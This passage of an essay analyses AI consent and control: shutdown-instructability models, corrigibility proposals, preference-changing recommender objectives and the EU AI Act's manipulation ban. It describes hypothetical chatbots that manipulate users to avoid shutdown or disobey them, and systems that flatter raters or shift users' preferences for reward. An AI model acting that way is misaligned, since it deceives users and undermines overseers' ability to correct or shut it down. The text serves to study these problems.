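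Steglich-Petersen and Munch agree that Sam may not act on his second-hand evidence, but they don't think the problem is that it is second-hand. If he arrived early and overheard Sally telling her friends, he would have first-hand evidence, and it would still seem wrong for him to act on it. They conclude that Sally has not yet consented, because she has not addressed her consent to Sam. On their view, G consents to R's act through something she says only if she properly addresses it to R.

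She can do this through a messenger. If Thomas asks Lisa to tell Sophia that she can borrow his lawn mower, Sophia has his consent. If he only mentions to Lisa that he consents, and Lisa happens to tell Sophia, Sophia has good evidence of what he would allow but does not have his consent.

This matters for a robot that watches its owner all day. Suppose it overhears her tell a guest that she would let it clear out the attic. It knows what she would allow, but on this view it has no permission to start. If she asks for coffee and the robot adds cream, the case is different, because it is only working out what her request covers. So a robot could infer a lot about the scope of consent it has been given, but could not infer consent itself from overheard remarks. Defenders of the mental view would disagree about the attic, since the owner may already have the attitude that they take consent to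 be.

Steglich-Petersen and Munch describe a woman who tells her friends that she consents to life-saving surgery, but loses consciousness before she can tell the surgeon. They think she has not consented, but that it may still be acceptable for the surgeon to operate because he can be confident that she would want it.

They see no need for a special standard of evidence for consent. Knowledge may be enough, or R may need more evidence when the stakes are higher, as with any other belief that R acts on. R should also tell G, before acting, if it learns something that might lead her to withdraw her consent. For example, a robot that finds bananas at ten times the usual price should check with its owner before buying them.

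### A chatbot that can influence whether it is shut down

Demski's proposal is informal, and it leaves open what a system must do to count as waiting for an informed instruction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give exact definitions for a single instruction, the request to shut down. Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time that a user spends talking to it. It might shape the conversation so that she does not ask it to stop, or ignore her request and open a new chat window. The model has five variables:

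- L (latent values) is 1 if the user benefits from the conversation and 0 if it harms her, each with a probability of 1/2.
- M (manipulate) is 1 if the chatbot manipulates her and 0 if it does not.
- H (human request) is 0 if she asks it to shut down and 1 if she lets it continue. Without manipulation, H = L. With manipulation, H = 1 − L, so she asks for the opposite of what is good for her.
- S is 0 if the chatbot shuts down and 1 if it keeps running. The chatbot chooses S after seeing H.
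- U is her utility, given by U = S(2L − 1). She gets 1 from a conversation that benefits her, −1 from one that harms her, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

Carey and Everitt compare two chatbot policies. The "respect-obey" policy does not manipulate the user and does what she asks (M = 0, S = H). The "manipulate-invert" policy manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she asks (M = 1, S = 1 − H). The table also includes a third policy, which manipulates her and then obeys.

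| Policy | If the conversation harms her (L = 0) | If it benefits her (L = 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | She asks it to stop, and it stops (0) | She lets it continue, and it continues (1) | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-invert | She lets it continue, but it stops (0) | She asks it to stop, but it continues (1) | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-obey | She lets it continue, and it continues (−1) | She asks it to stop, and it stops (0) | −1/2 |

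The first two chatbots keep running in the same situations, and the user does equally well with both. We can distinguish them by intervening on her request. Under do(H=0), the first shuts down and the second keeps running.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. In the formulas, E is a probability-weighted average, info_H stands for the values of the variables that directly influence the user's request, and U_{S=0} is the utility she would get if the system shut down.

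- **Obedience:** P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. The system always shuts down when she asks it to.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | info_H] < E[U_{S=0} | info_H], then H = 0. She asks for shutdown whenever letting the system carry on would be worse for her. The system must ensure this with probability 1.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does not leave her worse off than a neutral level of 0.

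Without the caution condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant user would never turn it off. In a comment on the forum post *winners of ai alignment awards research contest*, one of the two researchers gives the example of an AI that is juggling dynamite when someone shuts it down.

Shutdown alignment is a weaker condition that does not mention the user's request:

If E[U | info_H] < E[U_{S=0} | info_H], then P(S=0 | info_H) = 1.

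An aligned system shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse for the user, whether or not she asks.

The respect-obey policy is both instructable and aligned. Manipulate-invert is aligned but disobedient, so it is not instructable. The user still meets the formal definition of vigilance under manipulate-invert, even though manipulation has reversed her request. The expected utility in that definition depends on what the system will actually do, and this chatbot stops when the conversation harms her, so she has no harm left to prevent. Under manipulate-obey she is not vigilant, because she lets a harmful conversation continue. Vigilance therefore excludes manipulation only when it would lead the user to allow something harmful.

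### What the conditions guarantee

Carey and Everitt prove in Proposition 6 that an instructable policy never gives the user a negative average utility. If carrying on would be worse for her than shutdown, vigilance means that she asks the system to stop, and obedience means that it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good for her as shutdown. So on average she does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give her an average utility of at least 0.

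Proposition 9 states that every instructable policy is also aligned, because a vigilant user and an obedient system together produce shutdown whenever she needs it. The reverse is false, since manipulate-invert is aligned but not instructable. Theorem 10 gives conditions under which an aligned policy must also be weakly instructable, meaning that it is cautious, ensures vigilance and obeys the requests the user actually makes. The system must be cautious, must keep running in at least some cases, and must control whether it shuts down. Whenever the user asks it to stop or is not vigilant, it must also be too uncertain about her values to rule out that she needs it to stop.

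The manipulate-invert chatbot does not meet the last condition. It knows exactly how its manipulation changes the user's answer, so it can work out from that answer what is good for her. If she asks it to stop, it is certain that she benefits from the conversation.

But the chatbot could be wrong about how the manipulation affects her. If she is immune to it, so that H = L, the chatbot keeps running when the conversation harms her and stops when it would have benefited her. Her average utility falls to −1/2, while under the respect-obey policy it is still 1/2. Carey and Everitt give a similar example with three options, in which a system that learns people's preferences deliberately distorts a user's answer and then decodes it. If the system has the wrong model of how she responds, her expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if it had asked her honestly and done what she said.

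Manipulate-invert can also fail if the user's values change. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of changes in her values and behaviour if, after each change, she would still do at least as well as if the system had shut down. Suppose she comes to care only about being obeyed, and gets 1 when the chatbot does what she asks and −1 when it does not. Manipulate-invert always disobeys, so she gets −1. If the chatbot always shut down, she would get 0 on average, because that would match half of her requests. Respect-obey would give her 1. This example proves Proposition 15, that an aligned policy can be obstructive even under changes that leave the user vigilant.

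Theorem 14 states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all such changes. For the "only if" direction, a vigilant user asks the system to stop whenever she needs it to, whatever she has come to value, and an obedient system stops. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take any policy that sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, and construct values for which that failure leaves the user arbitrarily worse off.

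### Actual and hypothetical agreement

Carey and Everitt present their model as an account of human control, but it could also describe consent. Instructability resembles actual informed consent, because the system waits for the user's answer and does what she says. Her request is the token, vigilance is a kind of belief condition, and obedience means respecting a refusal. Caution resembles a voluntariness condition, because it stops R from making refusal disastrous for G.

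Alignment is closer to hypothetical consent, because it depends on what the user has reason to ask for rather than what she actually asks for. The manipulate-invert chatbot overrides what she said and gives her what she would have asked for if it had not manipulated her. This still seems to wrong her, much as the suitor wrongs the woman who wants him to kiss her hand but has told him not to.

We can test this comparison on earlier cases by treating "no operation" or "no treatment" as shutdown. The singer would do better without the operation, so she would refuse if she were vigilant. If she agrees because nobody has told her about the risk to her voice, she is not vigilant. The definition uses the information she has, but it takes the probabilities from the model rather than her own beliefs, so her agreement counts as a mistake even if she has never thought of the risk.

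However, the clinic with the deliberately weak test passes. A client whose result is "suitable" does no worse on average by agreeing than by refusing, so she is vigilant when she agrees. The clinic doesn't treat anyone who refuses, and refusing does no harm, so the clinic is also obedient and cautious. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. But the clinic gets its extra agreements by not gathering information, and their conditions do not rule that out.

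They acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation are possible. A system might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user would let it continue because the overall effect is good. It could also influence the user's mood, or even her preferences. Their definition does not mention the system's intentions, so it is easier to test but does not cover everything people object to in manipulation.

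Vigilance is also one-sided, because a user who asks for shutdown every time is vigilant. A system could therefore frighten her into turning it off and still be instructable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly drops an earlier requirement that systems not try to cause shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when a system's actions would lead to catastrophe. It keeps the ban on trying to prevent such requests. Consent is partly one-sided in the same way. A doctor who frightens a patient into refusing an operation may wrong her, but does not operate on her without permission.

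### Doing without the user's true utility

Carey and Everitt admit that they define both vigilance and caution in terms of the user's true utility function. To use them directly as constraints, we would need to know that function. But if we knew it, we could simply build a system that maximised it, and the user's instructions would be much less useful. Corrigibility was also supposed to protect people when a system is wrong about what they want. Enoch raised the same kind of worry, that hypothetical consent may add nothing to the reasons behind it.

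One reply is that instructions still protect her if her values change, as in the example of the user who wants to be obeyed. The definitions also separate the parts that depend on her values from those that do not. Anyone can test obedience without knowing her utility by sending a shutdown request and checking what happens. The tester must still decide what counts as shutting down, which is difficult if the system runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other AI systems.

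Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate vigilance. Developers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, train a system to explain the consequences of its plans, and look for signs of lying in its internal workings. These methods are meant to give the user the information she needs without first establishing what she ought to decide. They probably would not ensure vigilance with probability 1, and future work would need to show how close they must come.

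Removing the motive to manipulate is not enough either. Under utility indifference, developers compensate a system for the reward it would lose by being shut down, so it gains nothing by influencing whether the user asks for a shutdown, or by keeping her informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, such a system manipulates the user because this earns it reward for other reasons. She sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she needs, and her average utility is −1/4. For this reason, according to the comment on the forum post, anyone who relies on non-manipulation would have to show that it leads to vigilance.

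A system that has more information than its user may also have reasons to resist shutdown, even if their goals match. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a result to this effect, but studies when people should use their limited capacity for oversight rather than inferring their preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate goal. The system's first priority is to wait for a human to approve its action. It then gives decreasing weight to keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the system never gains by acting without approval to do its task better.

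This design makes the system wait even when it has information that the human lacks, but it does not make the human's answer good. Nayebi proves that a system can be corrigible and still leave people worse off on average. To show that this design benefits people, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless. So the system can wait without knowing anyone's true utility, but the proof that waiting benefits people relies on a condition that refers to that utility.

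The truthfulness goal does not fill this gap. A system fully meets it if every statement it makes is true, or if it makes no statements at all. Gorin's doctor would meet it whichever way he described the survival rate to his 90-year-old patient. A system that silently waited for approval would also meet it, even if the user had no idea what she was approving.

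## A system that changes what its user wants

Waiting for a person's instructions protects her less if the system can change which instructions she wants to give. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned in training that users end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries than if it keeps urging them to eat well. It reassures Alice, and she goes back to fast food and is satisfied. If asked now, she would agree to what the assistant did, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified.

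A system could change what Alice wants using only true statements, so her agreement might meet every condition that concerns false beliefs. To describe what went wrong, if anything did, we need a model in which a person's wants can change.

### A decision process with changing rewards

The usual model of a system that acts step by step is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. In the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues, the reward function can change too. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

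- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states, written θ, that the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
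- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to a step when she is in state θ.

A person in one cognitive state can score steps that happen while she is in another. For example, a sober person can say how she feels about being served more drinks later, when she will be drunk and want them.

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to compare her with how she would otherwise have been. Let π_noop be a policy of doing nothing at every step. The person may still change over time, and P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop) gives the probability of each way she might do so over H steps. A policy π influences her if it changes these probabilities:

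P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences her.

This definition is broad on purpose. It includes side effects that nobody intended. Because θ can include beliefs, it also includes telling a patient that an operation might paralyse her. So we still need something else to distinguish manipulation from other influence.

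### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state, or stays in it. He scores the two actions as follows:

| | System shows the content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want the content even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist and enjoy it, while converted Bob wants it even at times when he would no longer be a conspiracy theorist.

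Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward, Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). If the system never shows the content, natural Bob scores every step at 10, for a total of 10H. If it always shows the content, natural Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and converted Bob scores the other H − 1 at 100 each, for a total of 100H − 200.

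| Number of steps (H) | Never shows it | Always shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to change what the user wants. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A system that plans only two steps ahead would not change what Bob wants, but planning only a short way ahead causes other problems. A system that plans only one step ahead would choose clickbait, because the reward is immediate and users stop trusting the recommendations only later.

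The real-time objective is hard to defend by saying that natural Bob should have given conversion a lower score if it were really so bad. He would have to score the first exposure below −32,750 to outweigh a year of daily exposure. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Another example shows more clearly that maximising felt satisfaction differs from doing what someone agrees to. A system can put its user into a state in which she scores everything 20 points higher. In her ordinary state she gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and in the altered state she gives them 25 and 20, so she prefers inaction in both. Over three steps, inaction totals 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises her satisfaction therefore influences her, which she would refuse in either state.

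### The same numbers in a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

The numbers, states, actions and probabilities are the same as in Bob's case. But many people who object to converting Bob would think the trainer is doing its job. Others would call the nudges paternalistic, since Diana may have good reason to want some peace.

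Any rule that uses only the structure of the DR-MDP must classify both cases the same way. If the system manipulates Bob and the trainer does not manipulate Diana, the rule is wrong about one of them. So we cannot reliably detect manipulation from this structure alone.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends partly on what the model leaves out. Bob presumably ends up with false beliefs, but Diana need not, and she may have hired the trainer for this purpose. The model combines beliefs and preferences in θ without recording which beliefs are true, and it gives people no direct way to say how they would like to change. We could tell the two cases apart by adding this information, but someone could then write a new pair of stories that match on the added variables too. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could ever elicit everything that matters.

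### Whose scores should count?

An objective for a DR-MDP has to specify which of a person's preferences, as they change over time, are used to score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, using Bob and several other cases. One case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike it.

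| Objective | Whose scores count | What the system does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | Always shows the content | Nothing |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Always shows the content | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Nothing, unless he starts out converted | Always encourages him |
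| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Nothing | Always encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, with a ban on influence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, ignoring the future | Nothing, unless he is already converted | Always encourages him |
| Privileged reward | A self that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
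| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Nothing | Nothing |

If the initial self does the scoring, the system cannot improve its score by changing who does the scoring. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system keeps him one. If he returned to his natural state, it would convert him again against his current wishes. It would also push Derek into a life he then hates. Both problems come from treating the initial self's wishes as permanent, although people can normally withdraw their consent.

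Using the final self has the opposite problem, since a conversion that lasts until the end is judged by the preferences it created. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on human ratings. People rate an answer after they have read it, so a chatbot can raise its score by flattering or misleading them.

Banning influence altogether avoids both problems, but it would stop a therapy chatbot from helping anyone change. A privileged reward function allows good influence, but only if the designers know which of the user's selves is right. One such function is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

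### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD tries to allow good influence without deciding which self is right. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that the person would expect to give policy π if she judged every step from state θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

A policy passes only if every self the user could become likes it at least as much as inaction. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better for any self without making it worse for another.

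We can read this as unanimous hypothetical consent. Each self says whether it would accept the policy over having the system do nothing. It answers with the values and errors it would actually have, so nobody needs to work out what an ideal version of the person would want. Each self also compares the two options on its own scale, so it doesn't matter whether converted Bob's 100 means as much as natural Bob's 100. However, a self can prefer a policy without permitting it.

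Some policies that change what a user wants meet the condition. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom an AI could persuade to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the AI may persuade Taylor either way.

Natural Bob, by contrast, vetoes any exposure to the content. If the system shows it to him in k of the H steps, his total is 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k, which is less than the 10H he gives to inaction whenever k is above zero. By the same arithmetic, tired Diana vetoes every nudge, so the trainer has to leave her on the couch.

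Selves that the system would create also get a veto. Derek wants encouragement, but the system may not give it because the unhappy poet he would become would object. Even a self that never exists can have a veto, because Θ includes every state that some policy could produce. Suppose the system could also send Bob an accurate article about vaccines, which he would like to read. Converted Bob would hate this even more than inaction, so the system may not send the article, even if it will never convert him. A system that can change people in more ways may therefore do less for them. This might be a sensible precaution for a powerful system, but it is a poor account of consent, because Bob can surely agree to read an article without the consent of someone he might have become.

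The condition gives mixed results in the earlier cases about false beliefs. If θ includes what Marvin knows about his insurance, the condition rules out the operation his doctor lied to get him to accept. The doctor could have told him the truth, so one of Marvin's possible selves is informed and would refuse. But the condition also rules out treatment at the clinic that used the best test available, because some clients will learn afterwards that the treatment did not suit them, and those later selves also have a veto. If θ includes knowledge in this way, nobody could validly accept a gamble they might regret losing.

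Carroll and colleagues recognise that inaction will often be the only option that passes. They suggest that it may then be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

### Counsel and manipulation

A direct definition of good and bad influence might let us avoid the veto. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody has one, and that a useful one may not exist.

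People's wants have causes, including hormones, upbringing and the last conversation they had. But Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says that people ordinarily think about manipulation as if a person's will were a source of action with no causes behind it. If someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people attribute the press to the liar's will instead of yours. The better a system can predict how each remark will change what you want, the harder it is to find where its influence ends and your own will begins. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually push people towards its own goals while classifying everything it does as counsel.

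This argument is weaker against definitions of deception. A commenter on the post points out that we can describe a deceiver without mentioning free will: A gives H false beliefs, H acts on them, and A gets what it wants. Marvin's doctor fits this description. Cases like Alice's are harder because a system may change what someone wants without causing any false belief.

### Three baselines

Byrnes reviews several ways to draw the line, three of which use a baseline. The simplest baseline is what the person would want if the AI did nothing. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, suggested in 2024 penalizing an AI for moving people's values away from this baseline. Harms offered this as a stopgap and admitted that it would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that plain facts can also change what people want.

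In the comments, Harms replies that the penalty applies only to changes in terminal values, meaning what people care about for its own sake. An AI could tell you that the shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it would be penalized for telling you intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much you care about them. Byrnes then concedes that the objection may have been overstated, but does not know how to build such an abstract distinction into the brain-like AI systems he studies.

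The strict test of whether the risk to the singer's voice was material relied on the same distinction. Under Harms's rule, an AI could tell her about the risk, but it could not introduce her to former singers who are happy with their lives if meeting them would make her care less about her voice, though a good friend might well do so. The baseline also includes whatever other people would do to her if the AI did not intervene. If a cult would have recruited her, the AI would count as influencing her by preventing it.

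A second baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. The AI gives counsel if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away. This would allow the meeting with the former singers if reflection alone would lead her to care less about her voice. But Byrnes doubts that the conclusion is well defined, since a person with infinite time might go mad, and asks whether we would like the result. This baseline also brings back the idealized preferences that unambiguous desirability avoided.

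The third approach is to build an AI that doesn't try to affect what the person ends up wanting. The information it gives her may change what she wants, but the AI doesn't choose it for that purpose. This would rule out the clinic's deliberately weak test. Byrnes sees a lot of merit in this approach but rejects it because we need AI systems to explain difficult new ideas. To explain something well, a system has to detect where we are confused and work out how to correct us. It therefore has to try to influence what we end up believing, and our beliefs affect what we want.

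One commenter suggests that the AI could aim for people to understand all the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still rejected it, the AI would not press it further. This seems a good answer for a single decision. A doctor can work hard to make a patient understand a risk without caring whether she agrees to the operation. This approach is harder for an AI that also has goals of its own, because it would have to keep those goals from affecting which topics it explains and in what order.

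### Asking the person about the change

Other replies rely on the person's own view of how she might change. Demski, who proposed the household robot, draws on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen:

P_now(p | P_later(p) = x) = x

If you learn that you will later give p a probability of x, you should give it that probability now if you expect to have learned more by then, but not if you expect to be drunk. Demski calls a change "legitimate" if the person would defer to her later opinion in this way, and applies the idea to preferences too. For example, many people do not defer to the preferences they would have after trying heroin, and refuse to try it even though they know that they would enjoy it and want more.

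This test could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Natural Bob doesn't think his converted self would be a better judge of conspiracy theories, but tired Diana may admit that she will be right to be glad of the workout. But converted Bob would use the same test to reject a return to his old beliefs. Demski concedes that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

Another commenter summarises a proposal from an appendix to a report by the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers the future selves you could become as a result of each of its possible actions, and takes an action only if these selves approve of it on the whole. Suppose it could show you an advertisement so persuasive that you would want a world full of paperclips. The self who had seen it would approve, but the selves who had not could ask an honest AI what that world would be like, and nearly all of them would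 hate it. The AI would therefore not show you the advertisement.

Unlike ParetoUD, this proposal does not let one strange self block everything, but the result depends on how much weight each possible action gets. For example, if one experience would make you care much more about cats, the AI has to decide how many of your possible futures include it. The commenter suspects the proposal would give bad results with very superintelligent systems if it relied only on future humans.

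A simpler suggestion is to ask people for permission to change them. One commenter argues that if someone consents to manipulation, it becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching. Another replies that quite a few people consent to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. Consent at the start is partly a prediction that the changes will be good, and it doesn't cover everything the therapist might do. Reviewing the changes as they happen helps less if the system can also change how people judge their progress, so they may need to decide in advance which changes would make them stop.

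### Preferences that form during the asking

All of these baselines assume the person would want something in particular without the system's influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological evidence that people often form preferences while they are choosing or answering a question. For example, people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They also often come to like something more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. So asking for consent may help create the preference it is meant to reveal.

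Kanwal and Tran separate a person's beliefs, b, from her preferences, θ, and add a variable for how the system presents information and options. They then propose several constraints on influence, one of which limits how far a policy π can move her preferences away from a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ δ_max

Here d measures the distance between her average preferences at time t under the two policies. There is also a limit on the sum of these distances over time. Because the formula compares averages, it would miss a system that pushed Bob at random towards one of two opposite extremes. The DR-MDP's definition of influence compares whole distributions, so it would detect this.

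Whether a policy passes depends heavily on the baseline. Let θ be 0 for natural Bob and tired Diana, and 1 for converted Bob and energised Diana. If the baseline is doing nothing, both systems cause a difference of 1, so a limit of 0.5 rules out both. But Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as a human tutor in education. If we compare Diana's AI with a human trainer who would also have got her moving, the difference is 0 and the nudges pass. That result seems right, but we got it by deciding that a human trainer's influence is acceptable.

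Another constraint requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not increase on average. This separates Bob from Diana without a special baseline, because the conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate. It does not apply to moral disagreements, and true stories about pigs would satisfy it. A third constraint requires that, looking back at the end, she is not too dissatisfied with what happened. Once converted, Bob would be very satisfied, so this constraint would not protect him.

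Kanwal and Tran accept that choosing constraints and baselines requires moral judgements. They note that doing nothing is a bad baseline for someone with an addiction, since leaving her preferences alone may reduce her control over her life.

Constructed preferences also make hypothetical consent harder to evaluate. To find out what Bob would have said without the system's influence, we have to imagine someone asking him, and his answer may depend on which fair way of asking they use. Even complete knowledge of his actual values would then not be enough to determine whether he would have agreed. We could require that he would agree however the question was fairly put. This requirement is like unambiguous desirability, but it considers different ways of asking instead of different possible selves. It has a similar drawback, because people with unsettled preferences would rarely count as agreeing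 to anything.

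## The EU ban on manipulative AI and tests of language models

The European Union has had to draw a legal line between manipulation and persuasion while people still disagree about baselines. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main guide to what the ban means is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), although these do not bind the courts.

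Suppose Lena is about to cancel her subscription to a companion chatbot. The chatbot writes that it will be lonely without her, and adds that it is telling her this to make her feel guilty enough to stay. Lena sees what it is doing and doubts that software gets lonely, but she feels guilty anyway and pays for another year. She has no false belief that could explain what went wrong.

### Five conditions

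The ban applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | What the Commission takes it to mean | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Beliefs, for deceptive and subliminal techniques; not always for manipulative ones |
| Purpose or effect | The technique aims to distort behaviour substantially, or is capable of doing so | Neither beliefs nor a counterfactual choice directly |
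| Impaired ability | The person is much less able to make an informed decision | Beliefs, and the ability to form them |
| Changed decision | The person decides something she would not otherwise have decided | A counterfactual choice |
| Significant harm | The decision seriously harms someone, or is reasonably likely to | Neither |

To make an informed decision, a person must understand her options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect her behaviour. Courts do not ask as much of surgeons, who must disclose the risks of an operation but need not explain how their wording might sway the patient. Lena understands this last point because the chatbot told her. However, the Commission also takes into account a reduced ability to make autonomous decisions, and the Act's preamble covers people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. The ban could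 therefore cover Lena's guilt trip, though for reasons that have little to do with what she believes.

The meaning of "otherwise" is also unclear. In different passages, the European Commission compares the person's decision with what she would have done without the technique, without any contact with the system, or with full awareness of the influences on her. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose another chatbot tells a man about a loan and shows him a fake countdown, and he takes the loan. He would still have taken it without the countdown, but he would never have heard of it without the chatbot, and he would have refused it on principle if he had known the countdown was fake.

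| Comparison | Did the guilt trip change Lena's decision? | Did the countdown chatbot change the man's? |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation without the technique | Yes | No |
| No contact with the chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Same conversation with full awareness | No | Yes |

Comparing a person's decision with the one they would have made without any contact with the chatbot is too broad, since every useful recommendation would count as changing a decision. Comparing it with the one they would have made with full awareness misses Lena's case, because she was fully aware and still paid. Removing only the technique seems the best way to find out what it did, but someone has to decide what the chatbot would have written instead.

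Authorities will usually ask how the technique affects an average member of the group it targets, a test that comes from EU consumer law. The D.C. Circuit's prudent patient standard has the same problem as this test, because an average person may be unmoved by something that decides the matter for a singer, or for Lena. When the manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may look at a specific individual. They do not have to show that the technique changed anyone's decision, as long as it was likely to change decisions.

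The harm condition separates the ban most clearly from a test of consent. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban does not cover this chatbot because it is unlikely to cause significant harm, and the Commission does not say that the users agreed to the techniques. A smoker who would have refused them could still complain that nobody asked her. Lena's subscription fee is probably not a significant harm either, so the ban would not protect her even if her case met every other condition.

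In another of the Commission's examples, a language-learning app that openly uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if users are given the relevant information and freely agree. So consent can make a technique acceptable, but a lack of consent is not enough to ban it.

### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

An amending regulation added two bans to Article 5 that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the ban's wording, which requires consent to that particular generation or manipulation of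 the material.

Neither addition changes the ban on manipulation. Unlike the ban, the addition on intimate images requires an actual act of consent, so nobody has to show that the person would have refused or that the image harmed her. It still relies on an account of manipulation, because a court would have to decide whether she consented freely if someone used a guilt trip to get her explicit consent.

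About a year after the original bans began to apply, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, but these concerned the safety, security and copyright compliance of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. There still seems to be no public case about manipulation under Article 5(1)(a), so no court has had to choose between the three comparisons.

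Consumer law may deal with some of these techniques first. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the consumer directive that inspired the average-person test. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the act would explicitly ban "dark patterns", online designs that deceive or manipulate consumers, including misleading claims that a product is about to run out.

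### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A year before the DR-MDP paper, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, described manipulation by AI in terms of four features:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
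- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off than she would otherwise have been.

None of these is sufficient for manipulation, and there are plausible counterexamples to the claim that any of them is necessary:

| Feature | The feature without manipulation | Manipulation without the feature |
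|---|---|---|
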